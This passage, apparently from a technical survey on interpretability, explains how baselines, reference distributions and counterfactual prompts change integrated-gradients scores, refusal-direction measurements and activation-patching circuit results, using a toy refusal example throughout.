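Zero, however, can mean different things in different encodings. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then shifted the values to run from −1 to 0, and built a second network whose first layer cancelled the shift:

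$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

The two networks had the same weights and gave the same output for every digit, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zero produced different heatmaps for them. Zero was the darkest value in the original encoding and the brightest in the shifted one, so we could say that the method compared the digit with a dark screen in one case and a bright screen in the other.

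When Kindermans and colleagues shifted every image uniformly, a baseline of all-dark pixels gave matching heatmaps, whichever number represented dark. When they added a checkered pattern instead, the dark baseline failed too, and the checks appeared in the heatmap. The scores stay the same only if the baseline shifts with the data. If $x$ and $x'$ both shift by $m$, the distance between them and the gradients along the path stay the same.

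Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, found that a baseline can hide relevant features even when the encoding doesn't change. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero, so the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the label "killer whale". In their medical example, a blood sugar level of zero would kill a patient, but if the baseline is also zero, blood sugar gets no credit for a model's prediction that the patient is in danger.

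They tried four other baselines for images, and each had its own drawback:

- The valid image farthest from the real one avoids zero distances, but it contains a great deal of information about the real image.
- A blurred copy looks like missing information, but it favours sharp detail over smooth areas.
- Uniform random noise will, by chance, match some pixels of the real image, and those pixels then get little credit.
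- Gaussian noise around the real image has the same problem.

To rank baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measured how quickly the network lost confidence in the right label. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them. Removing a pixel means replacing it with something else, so the test also requires choosing a baseline. The researchers did not name a best baseline.

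### Averaging over many baselines

*Expected gradients* reduces the dependence on any single baseline by drawing many baselines from a collection and averaging the scores. The averaged scores add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over the collection, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) sets out. The collection must still be chosen, and that choice can matter just as much as the choice of a single baseline.

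Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, showed this for Shapley values, another way to share out credit. One adds the features in every possible order and averages the change that each makes when it goes in. Until a feature goes in, it takes its value from a reference input. (For the toy refusal score, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree exactly from any single baseline.)

Their example has the same form as the toy refusal score. A model recommends a job applicant at a removals firm only if the applicant is male and good at lifting. In an invented population, 50% of applicants are both, 40% are men who lift badly and 10% are neither. Merrick and Taly explain the model's score of 1 for a man who lifts well:

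- Measured from another man who lifts well, neither feature gets any credit.
- Measured from a man who lifts badly, lifting gets 1.
- Measured from someone who is neither, each gets 1/2.

Weighting these by their frequency gives lifting a score of $0.4 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.45$ and being male a score of 0.05. If all four combinations of the features were equally common, each feature would score 0.375. The model's output depends on both features in the same way, so the ninefold gap comes entirely from the population being mostly men.

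The same arithmetic applies to refusal, with request form in place of being male and harm in place of lifting. If 90% of the reference prompts are requests, harm will get most of the credit, even though the toy score requires both features. A collection of everyday instructions such as Alpaca consists largely of requests, so using it as the reference would tend to make request form look unimportant.

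Averages can also hide large effects. In a model of bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had the largest score, ignoring sign, in over 60% of the individual comparisons. Its average score was tiny because the positive and negative scores cancelled out. Irrelevant references caused a different problem in a model of income. When the researchers drew reference values uniformly from each feature's whole range, almost all the credit for one person's prediction went to capital gains. That person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data, but nearly every reference had some because a uniform draw almost never produces exactly zero.

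They advise choosing the comparison to fit the question. They looked at a rejected loan application that a model had given a default risk of 0.28. Compared with all applications, the applicant's income, credit score and debt ratio each had a score of 0.00. Compared with accepted applications only, the scores were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts mattered most in both comparisons, but someone who saw only the first might think the other three factors had played no part in the rejection. For a refused prompt, the equivalent of comparing with accepted applications is comparing with prompts that the model answers.

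### Choosing an alternative output as well

All these choices concern the input, but a researcher can also put a contrast in the output. Yin and Neubig (2022) did this for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary attribution methods tend to attribute this prediction to the last word, "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". Yin and Neubig therefore attributed the difference between the model's scores for "barking" and for each alternative. By this measure, "dog" raised the score for "barking" relative to "crying", and "stop" raised it relative to "walking".

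They tested the method on sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should matter, and contrastive scores usually identified that word better than ordinary scores did. They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 would produce. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation. With one gradient-based method, they were right 64.0% of the time with ordinary explanations and 65.6% with contrastive ones. That gain is statistically significant but small. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) later applied the approach to newer models to study why a model preferred a particular wrong token to a plausible alternative.

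A foil doesn't remove the need for a baseline. Suppose $F$ is the model's score for "Sorry" minus its score for "Sure". Integrated gradients then shares out

$$\big[s_{\text{Sorry}}(x) - s_{\text{Sure}}(x)\big] - \big[s_{\text{Sorry}}(x') - s_{\text{Sure}}(x')\big]$$

Suppose "Sorry" scores 8 and "Sure" scores 2 on the bomb question, a difference of 6. If the baseline is a cake question where they score 1 and 5, there are $6 - (-4) = 10$ points to divide up. If the baseline is a blank input where both score 3, there are $6 - 0 = 6$. A caption therefore has to name the baseline as well as the foil, "Sure".

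### Baselines for language models

Researchers have not agreed on a baseline for attributing the outputs of language models. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four for the text model RoBERTa: zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average embedding. It recommends choosing one for which the model's output is near zero. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, uses the embedding of a single space. *XU-RS* (2026) averages over real prompts, using 256 for one model and three collections of 1,024 for another.

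The zero baseline can produce misleading scores. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) asked which words led a Llama 3.2 model to predict that a person was "liberal". The gradient at the real input pointed to "Columbia". Integrated gradients from zero gave so much credit to the earliest words that "Columbia" hardly stood out.

Liu and colleagues then looked at the gradients along the path. Near the zero end, the vectors resemble nothing in the model's training, and the gradients were large and fell mostly on the first few positions. They attributed this to *attention sinks*, the tendency of transformers to direct much of their attention to the first tokens regardless of content. Further along, the highest scores often went to words like "and". If the same thing happened with "How do I make a bomb?", "How" could score higher than "bomb" for reasons unrelated to refusal.

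The damage varied a lot between models. The researchers blanked out the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell, so a bigger fall means a better ranking. On one dataset, integrated gradients scored 0.69 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, while multiplying the input by its gradient scored 1.12. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, the figures were 0.69 and 1.56. For two Qwen models, the methods scored about the same, and for a larger Gemma 3 model on a translation task, integrated gradients beat every other method. *GrAInS* (2025), which describes its baseline as a masked or zero embedding, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared.

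Zero is a risky baseline for a language model, but it doesn't always give bad results. Liu and colleagues also blank words by setting them to zero in their main test, though they repeated the test with padding tokens as a check.

### Where is zero on a refusal scale?

Measuring how much refusal an activation contains requires a starting point as well as a refusal direction. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that earlier work used the origin, the vector of all zeros, as this point without justifying the choice.

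Let $r$ be the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. Any activation $v$ splits into a multiple of $r$ and a remainder $u$ at right angles to it:

$$v = \alpha r + u, \qquad u \cdot r = 0$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $r$ removes $u$ and gives the coordinate:

$$\alpha = \frac{r \cdot v}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

This coordinate is zero at the origin, so anyone who reads it as an amount of refusal assumes that the origin means "no refusal". Now choose a reference value $v_0$ and split up the displacement from it instead, so that $v - v_0 = \alpha r + u$. The same step gives

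$$\alpha = \frac{r \cdot (v - v_0)}{\lVert r \rVert^2} = \frac{r \cdot v}{\lVert r \rVert^2} - \frac{r \cdot v_0}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

The last term is the same for every activation. A function with a constant term like this is called *affine*, which explains the title. A linear function has no constant term. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is also affine.

Marshall and colleagues question whether the origin represents the absence of a behaviour, because most behaviours in a network have a typical level above zero and activations usually lie far from the origin.

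For example, if the harmful mean along some direction is 5 and the harmless mean is 2, then $r = 3$.

| Activation | Distance from the origin | The same, in units of $r$ | From the harmless mean, in units of $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 0 | 0 | −2/3 |
| Harmless mean | 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A new prompt | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Harmful mean | 5 | 5/3 | 1 |

The new prompt scores 3 when measured from the origin. Measured from the harmless mean, it is one third of the way from harmless to harmful. The third column is the easiest to misread, because the new prompt scores exactly 1 there, which a reader could take to mean "as much refusal as a typical harmful prompt". The average harmless prompt, which the model presumably answers, scores 2/3 in the same column.

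The last two columns show the same order of prompts and the same gaps between them, but different ratios. Measured from the origin, the harmful mean has 2.5 times the "refusal" of the harmless mean, which is no more meaningful than saying that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C.

The refusal direction doesn't depend on the origin from which scores are measured. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that subtracting one mean from another cancels any constant offset. Two teams can therefore find the same direction but disagree on how much refusal a prompt contains, because they measure from different origins.

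If the reference value $v_0$ is the harmless mean, the harmless set affects both $r$ and $v_0$. Suppose a researcher replaces the everyday prompts with harmless edits of the harmful ones, and the harmless mean rises from 2 to 4. The activation at 3 was a third of the way from the harmless mean to the harmful mean. Now $r = 1$, and the same activation scores $(3-4)/1 = -1$, which puts it well below the harmless mean.

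To test their account, Marshall and colleagues checked whether a given position on the scale goes with the same behaviour whatever the prompt. They used ten open-weight models, with harmful requests from AdvBench and everyday ones from Alpaca, and another model judged whether each reply was a refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts had more similar refusal rates when the researchers placed them at the same position, measured from the harmless mean, than when they moved every activation by a fixed amount from its starting point. In Llama 3 8B the rates were close but not identical, and they converged slightly beyond the two means instead of at them. The researchers suggest that the direction may be flawed, or that a straight line may not capture all of refusal.

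The clearest evidence against measuring from zero came from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries a running state from token to token. It produced an incoherent string of digits and fragments when the reference was zero, but normal sentences when the reference was the harmless mean. A possible explanation is the size of the harmless mean's component along $r$, $r \cdot v_0$. The two scales agree when this component is close to zero, but if it is large, zero may be far from the model's normal activations along $r$. Marshall and colleagues found that using zero changed the activations much more in this model than in Llama 2.

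This is good evidence that the origin was a bad reference in one model, but it isn't evidence that the harmless mean is the true point of "no refusal". That mean is an average over Alpaca prompts, so it includes whatever slight tendency to refuse those prompts produce. The affine view has since been used beyond refusal, and *MidSteer* (2026) bases a general steering framework on it.

### Some references are better than others

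A critic could accept all this and still argue that it proves less than it seems to. Every score needs a reference, but there are good reasons for choosing some references, and researchers can debate those reasons.

Cui and Fan defend the black image as a baseline by arguing that zero is the default pixel value, so we implicitly compare a picture with a black one when we describe it. They admit that a black image doesn't produce a blank output. DETR, a model that draws boxes around objects, still returns boxes and class scores for it. They therefore treat those outputs as the zero point. This seems reasonable, because the baseline's output needn't be zero if researchers report it. But the scores then explain only the difference from that output, so they can't be read as shares of the whole output.

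Training can also give a baseline its meaning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) studies a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked words. The mask token stands for "no information here" throughout training, so the model learns to treat it that way. Both ends of the path are therefore familiar to the model, though a blend of 40% word and 60% mask may not be. Most chat models predict one token after another and have no such token. According to the paper, these models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

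For refusal, the question being asked can justify the choice of reference. Someone who asks "why refuse *this* request?" takes for granted that the input is a request. "How do I make a cake?" is also a request, and it is ordinary text that the model answers. Zeros have none of these advantages. The harmless mean is likewise a better reference value than the origin, because it moves with the activations if their encoding shifts, and because researchers can check how the model treats the prompts it comes from. These reasons rule out some references but leave more than one. The average over everyday prompts and the average over edited twins both qualify, and as the example showed, the same activation can have a positive score measured from one and a negative score measured from the other.

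The origin has a clear meaning only at the very end of the network. There, a language model scores "Sorry" and "Sure" with one row of weights each, much as the classifiers studied by Jacovi and colleagues score their classes. Along the difference between those two rows, zero means that the two openings score equally, provided the model adds no separate constant to each score. Earlier layers have no such built-in link between a position and a reply, so a researcher who reports an amount of refusal there has to say which prompts define zero.

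## How do patching results depend on the counterfactual prompt?

In activation patching, the model's output on the counterfactual prompt defines a score of zero. The prompt also supplies one of the two activations that a researcher swaps, so changing it can affect a component's score through both the baseline and the activation.

Two patching studies can disagree because the researchers chose different counterfactuals and so asked different questions. One team may also have put the model into a state that ordinary text never produces, or the teams may have sampled different prompts and got different results by chance. Sometimes the disagreement is only apparent, because two circuits with few parts in common perform the same function.

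### Patching in two directions

A researcher can patch to *restore* a behaviour or to *disrupt* it. Take the bomb question as the original prompt and a harmless request as the counterfactual. To restore refusal, she runs the model on the harmless request, copies in one activation from the bomb question, and checks whether the model moves towards refusing. To disrupt refusal, she runs the model on the bomb question, copies in one activation from the harmless request, and checks whether the model moves towards answering. (Many papers call these "denoising" and "noising", even when nobody has added any noise.)

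Both directions need an original run, a counterfactual run and a patched run. She scores each one, for example by taking the model's score for "Sorry" minus its score for "Sure". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* normalises the effect of a restoring patch like this:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{counterfactual}}{\text{original} - \text{counterfactual}}$$

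An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the behaviour. A component that works against the behaviour gets a negative score. For a disrupting patch, the same formula gives the share of the behaviour that remains, so the damage is 1 minus that share.

Suppose a model's refusal score is the sum of the outputs of two components, A and B, and a constant of −10. Component A responds mainly to "How do I make" wording, and slightly more strongly when the object is dangerous. Component B responds only to danger.

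| | Bomb question | "How do I make a model?" | Yoga prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Component B | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Refusal score | 8 | −2 | −10 |

With the yoga prompt as the counterfactual, restoring A raises the score from −10 to −1:

$$\frac{-1-(-10)}{8-(-10)} = \frac{9}{18} = 0.5$$

With the question about a model as the counterfactual, restoring A raises the score from −2 to −1:

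$$\frac{-1-(-2)}{8-(-2)} = \frac{1}{10} = 0.1$$

Both numbers are correct. Component A accounts for half of the difference between the bomb question and the yoga prompt, but only a tenth of the difference between the bomb question and its twin. A researcher who keeps every component with an effect above 0.2 would include A in the circuit when using the yoga prompt and leave it out when using the twin.

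Restoring component B adds 9 points in both cases, but it scores 0.5 against the yoga prompt and 0.9 against the twin only because the denominator is different.

A very small denominator can make the ratio meaningless. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied a faithfulness score with the same kind of denominator. The circuit's error, which would ideally be 0, was low for most similar sentences but reached about 20 for one. They found that extreme errors usually came from sentences where the full model's output barely differed between the original and the counterfactual, and that the circuit's output in these cases was not wildly wrong. A study of refusal could have the same problem if it paired a borderline request with a twin that the model only just answers.

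In the example with A and B, restoring and disrupting give matching results because the outputs add up. The results differ when components combine in other ways. In the earlier toy model, harm ($H$) and explicitness ($E$) are both 0 if the counterfactual is harmless and vague.

| Rule | Effect of restoring $H$ alone | Damage from disrupting $H$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only if $H$ and $E$ are both 1 | 0 | 1 |
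| Refuse if either is 1 | 1 | 0 |

Restoring a component shows whether it is enough to bring refusal back with everything else as it was on the counterfactual prompt, while disrupting it shows whether refusal depends on it with everything else as it was on the original. Under the "both" rule, a researcher who only restored components would miss $H$. With a harmless but explicit counterfactual, $E$ would already be 1, so restoring $H$ would score 1.

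### Different counterfactuals, different questions

Much of the evidence comes from a small task in which GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues described for this task includes three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name into the output.

In *Towards Best Practices*, whether patching found the name mover heads depended on which names the counterfactual changed. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they missed most of these heads. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every version of the method. Both counterfactuals disturb the answer, but changing the second "John" mainly alters which name repeats, while changing the first two names alters which names are available to copy.

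A strong counterfactual can also hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2's circuit has two heads that lower the score of the correct name. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.0005. Restoring either head could barely lower that probability further, so patching with probability as the measure found neither. Both heads showed up when the measure was the difference between two names' scores, which can fall without limit. Patching with probability could also miss a component that pushes a model away from refusing, if the counterfactual is a yoga prompt that already makes "Sorry" almost impossible.

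Work on memorised text shows how far the question can shift within one study. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the parts of GPT-Neo 125M that make it recite passages from its training data. They started from 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could continue word for word, and built two sets of pairs:

- For the decision to recite, they took passages cut off one word before the model would start reciting. They paired each with a similar passage that the model had not memorised, but after which it predicted the same word that the memorised text contained.
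- For continuing to recite, they kept the passage fixed and changed the next word. "Fazalur Rehman is a Pakistani field" continues the memorised text, and the model then predicts "hockey". "Fazalur Rehman is a Pakistani politician" leaves it.

Circuits from the decision pairs could both start recitation and keep it going, while circuits from the continuation pairs could only keep it going. By analogy, patching between the bomb question followed by "Sorry" and the same question followed by "Sure" could find what keeps a refusal going but miss what starts it. Lasy and colleagues also found that the circuits that prevented recitation worked across several kinds of text, including computer code and emails, while those that induced it were more specific to one kind.

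Testing a finished circuit raises the same issue, because researchers have to replace the activations outside it with something. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested it with other reasonable choices. They varied whether they replaced whole components or single connections between components, whether they did so at every word or only at selected words, and whether the new activations came from one other sentence or an average over many. Some combinations gave scores below 0% and others above 100%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier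 studies, no two of which had used the same combination.

They argue that the choice of replacement activations partly defines the task, and demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose workings are known. The transformer reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries useful information only about each character's position. Swapping in activations from another input leaves this information intact, since the third character is third in every input, so the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit under this test. Replacing the activations with zeros removes the position information, which makes the connection appear essential. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

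This had already caused a misleading result. Earlier researchers tested three automatic methods for finding circuits, all of which swapped activations between inputs or approximated such swaps. They compared the results with the circuit that zeroing activations would give, and the methods seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that swapping would give, and adjusted two of the methods to score single connections, all three matched it perfectly.

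For refusal, setting activations outside a circuit to zero could remove the model's ability to recognise a request or write a sentence, so a circuit would have to include those abilities to pass the test. Using activations from a harmless request instead would leave most of those abilities in place.

The contrast text can even determine whether a method finds anything. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) built circuits in Gemma-2-2B from *features*, which a separate network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the model's activations. They linked two features in different layers if both were active on the same prompt and pointed in similar directions, then kept the links that were more common on target prompts than on contrast prompts. They did not use patching, but the contrast prompts had the same role as a counterfactual.

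They kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the contrast prompts. The table gives each new circuit's overlap with the original (links found in both circuits divided by links found in either) and the similarity of the resulting steering vectors (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

| Behaviour | Contrast text | Links in common | Vector similarity | Reduction in the behaviour |
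|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Original set | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| Toxicity | New sample of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity | Wikipedia | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 |
| Toxicity | General web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy | Original set | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| Sycophancy | New sample of the same kind | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Sycophancy | Wikipedia | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0 |
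| Sycophancy | General web text | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0 |

For toxicity, using general web text as the contrast case replaced nearly all the links, but the steering vector still reduced toxic output and kept a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.60. That corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees, so the two directions are different but far closer than random directions would be in a space of this size. The vector is more stable than the links because it averages the directions of many features, and different sets of features can have much the same average.

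For sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe, the method failed when the comparison text was unrelated Wikipedia articles. The target prompts were multiple-choice questions, so, as Saadatinia and colleagues explain, the comparison could no longer separate sycophancy from the multiple-choice format. Comparing harmful questions with harmless commands creates the same kind of confound.

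### Inputs that ordinary text never produces

In *Towards Best Practices*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda tested whether adding random noise to a prompt gives the same results as replacing words. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and restored the activations of several neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, where earlier work had concluded that the model recalls facts. The peak was barely visible when they replaced words instead. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

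However, on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacing numbers gave a sharper peak than adding noise did. The researchers also don't call the results from noise illusory.

In the task with John and Mary, the researchers found signs that noise removes the intended information but also damages the mechanisms they were trying to study. On ordinary sentences, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After a swap of names, the name movers behaved as usual, with the two names' roles reversed. After noise, they split their attention between the names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide the name movers fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a swap (a normalised effect of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). One early head that normally helps with the task also appeared to hurt performance after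 noise.

Zhang and Nanda patched only in the restoring direction, and their models had at most 6 billion parameters. Still, their argument for replacing words seems sound, because sentences about the Colosseum do appear in a model's training data.

The amount of noise also matters. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) varied it from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that the circuit changed. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at a noise level of around 0.2. They say that low noise tests which components respond to small disturbances, while high noise tests which respond to large ones, so changing the level changes the question. That's reasonable, but more noise also takes the model further from normal text, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

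Replacing activations with zeros can disrupt a model more than replacing them with activations from a counterfactual prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits for copying a sequence of words in five Pythia models. In the three largest, adding certain connections to a core circuit raised accuracy by 45 to 76 percentage points when activations in the rest of the model were replaced with those from a counterfactual prompt. With zeros instead, adding the same connections raised accuracy by less than half a point because these models had fallen to near chance, where a test reveals little about any connection.

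Using two natural prompts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A patched run still mixes activations from both prompts, and no single prompt may produce that mixture. This is more likely when the bomb question is paired with a yoga prompt, which differs from it almost everywhere, than when it is paired with a one-word edit of itself.

### How much is chance?

Patching results can vary even when the counterfactual stays the same, so a researcher needs to know how much they vary before attributing a change to the counterfactual. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation for three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. For GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of each connection for each input. These effects varied a lot from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation that was often about half the mean. With the faster gradient-based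 method that researchers usually use to estimate these effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

The circuits varied too. Méloux and colleagues resampled each original dataset 100 times, with replacement, and found a circuit for each sample. On average, two such circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. The figure was 79% for new datasets from the same generator and 80% for paraphrased prompts. So if two studies use different counterfactuals and find circuits that overlap by 56%, those circuits differ no more than resampling alone made them differ here. This is even clearer in Saadatinia and colleagues' results for sycophancy, where Wikipedia text cut the overlap to zero, but a new sample of the same kind of contrast prompt was enough to cut it to 0.20.

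Better methods can remove some of the noise. Wu and colleagues replaced a common gradient-based score with one that tracks how each activation changes between the counterfactual and the original. With the new score, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as before and were about as faithful.

Seemingly irrelevant differences in prompt wording can change which circuit researchers find. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small makes a verb agree with its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with heavy overlap between circuits within each group and almost none across groups. In one case, they patched a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence and found that it encouraged singular verbs in another. Circuits also depended on templates in a second model and in two other tasks, and the researchers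 doubt that a task with endless possible phrasings has any single comprehensive circuit.

This seems to conflict with the 80% overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. Both results could be true if each dataset mixes several templates, because the averages would be similar across datasets even though the circuits for individual templates differ.

In refusal studies, the two prompts in a matched pair usually share a template. If every pair in a study has the form "How do I make a ...?", the resulting circuit may be specific to that phrasing, and testing more pairs of the same form would not reveal this.

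### When several components each suffice

Suppose two components each write a signal strong enough to make the model refuse. Disrupting either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero. A researcher would conclude that neither matters, although disrupting both would end the refusal.

Philosophers call an outcome *overdetermined* when several causes are each enough to produce it. The usual example is two people who throw rocks at a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The window would still have broken if either rock had been thrown alone, so a test that checks whether the outcome depends on each rock individually finds no cause. Aaron Mueller argued in 2024 that counterfactual tests in interpretability research miss causes in the same way when several components are each enough for the outcome.

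A related problem arises when one component takes over only after another fails. Makou and colleagues describe earlier work by McGrath and others in which researchers disabled important attention heads and other heads increased their contribution. A disrupting patch therefore underestimates how much the disabled heads contributed to the original run, when the backup heads did little.

Restoring is a better test for overdetermination. If the counterfactual prompt triggers neither component, then restoring either one brings refusal back, and each scores 1. The scores then add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole. A researcher can also disrupt components in pairs, but there are soon too many combinations to try. A model with 1,152 attention heads has 662,976 pairs, and the redundancy may involve three or more heads.

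The choice of counterfactual can hide overdetermination before any patching starts. Suppose a model refuses any request that names a weapon or states an intention to hurt someone. If a request does both, the model will still refuse after an edit that removes only the weapon. The original and the counterfactual then have nearly the same refusal score, so the denominator of the normalized patching effect is close to zero and a researcher would normally discard the pair. There are good reasons to discard such pairs, but a dataset that keeps only small edits that turn a refusal into an answer will contain few requests that the model has two separate reasons to refuse.

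### Different circuits can do the same work

Redundancy also explains how two circuits can look different and work equally well. Many automatic methods remove connections one at a time and keep those whose removal hurts performance. If either of two connections is enough, the method can remove one without hurting performance, but must then keep the other. Small differences in the prompts can determine which one it keeps.

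Suppose a task needs 40 particular connections and 60 further steps, and that either of two connections can carry out each of those steps. Every complete circuit has 100 connections. If two runs of the method choose between the alternatives at random, they will agree on about 30 of the 60 steps and share 70 connections in total. The overlap is

$$\frac{70}{100+100-70} = \frac{70}{130} \approx 0.54$$

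although both circuits do the task perfectly and in the same way. Size has an effect too. If one circuit lies entirely inside another that is twice as large, their overlap is only 0.5.

For example, Méloux and colleagues looked for a circuit that Llama 3.2 uses to complete a range of years with a later year. They found 16 connections when they replaced activations with those from a counterfactual prompt, and 28 when they replaced them with averages. The reported overlap was 0.571, which is 16 divided by 28, so the smaller circuit must lie wholly inside the larger one. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about 20% of inputs. On this task, using averages instead of counterfactual activations added connections but didn't point to a different mechanism.

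The most direct test of natural alternatives comes from *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), which studied ESM-3, a model that predicts missing amino acids in proteins. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with small mutations. When one copy is missing an amino acid, the model can fill it in from the other copy. To find the circuit that does this, the researchers needed counterfactual proteins in which the other copy no longer helped.

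The researchers compared circuits from four ways of spoiling that copy: replacing every amino acid with its most similar alternative, replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones, shuffling the segment, and blanking it out. Replacing every amino acid with a similar one gave the smallest circuits, which lay largely inside the circuits from the other counterfactuals, especially for copies with mutations. They also tested each circuit with the counterfactuals used to find the others, and faithfulness stayed comparable.

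They also checked individual neurons. Of the neurons they found using similar amino acids, 83% turned up again when they shuffled the segment instead. The figure was 73.5% for neurons they had matched to biological concepts. Some of those concepts came from the same table of similar amino acids they had used to build the counterfactuals. If the table had created those findings, many more should have disappeared with shuffling.

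Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual affected how compact the circuit was more than it affected the mechanism. The evidence supports this for their task, but they compared circuits for only four of their ten original counterfactuals, all strong ones that harmed the model's predictions about equally. They left out versions that changed just 20% of the segment, which had a weaker effect. The four they kept all removed the match between the two copies.

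Makou and colleagues tested function more thoroughly, but they varied how common the words in the prompt were and kept the counterfactual design fixed. The model had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, so after "A B C D ... A B C" it should predict "D". The counterfactual replaced the second "A B C" with random words. They used four frequency bands and a mixed set, and took three samples for each of these five conditions in five models, which produced 75 circuits.

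Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 0.37 to 0.76 on average, depending on the model. Circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 more, so nearly all the difference came from rerunning the method on new samples rather than from how models copy rare and common words.

To test what the differing connections did, the researchers took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one frequency band. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the band the added connections came from, which suggests that they weren't specialized for words of that frequency. Adding random connections helped very little. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers moved activations from a run with words of one frequency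 into a run with words of another, these models gave the answer that matched the moved activations at least 94% of the time.

To check that their method could also detect different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the method correctly detected a difference in function in those models. Their results on verb agreement mostly matched those on copying.

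Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that two circuits work differently. Stronger evidence would be a circuit that works under the conditions it was found under but fails under the other team's, which researchers can check by running each circuit under both. Lasy and colleagues found such a failure in circuits that kept recitation going but couldn't start it. Wu and colleagues' reversed verb is another, although it is a single case.

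These results are consistent if we consider what each change of counterfactual removed. All four protein counterfactuals removed the repeat, and changing the frequency of the words did not change the copying task. The two sets of recitation pairs isolated different steps, and the circuits differed in what they could do. The usual contrast cases for refusal are more like the recitation pairs, since a yoga prompt removes far more of the bomb question than a one-word edit does. Experiments on refusal itself would have to test whether its circuits differ between such counterfactuals, but the protein study gives little reason to assume that they agree.

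## What does a harmful-versus-harmless comparison pick out?

Most studies of refusal directions compare harmful prompts with everyday instructions. The two sets differ in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses, but also in subject matter and often in phrasing. The resulting direction can reflect any of these differences.

### The standard recipe

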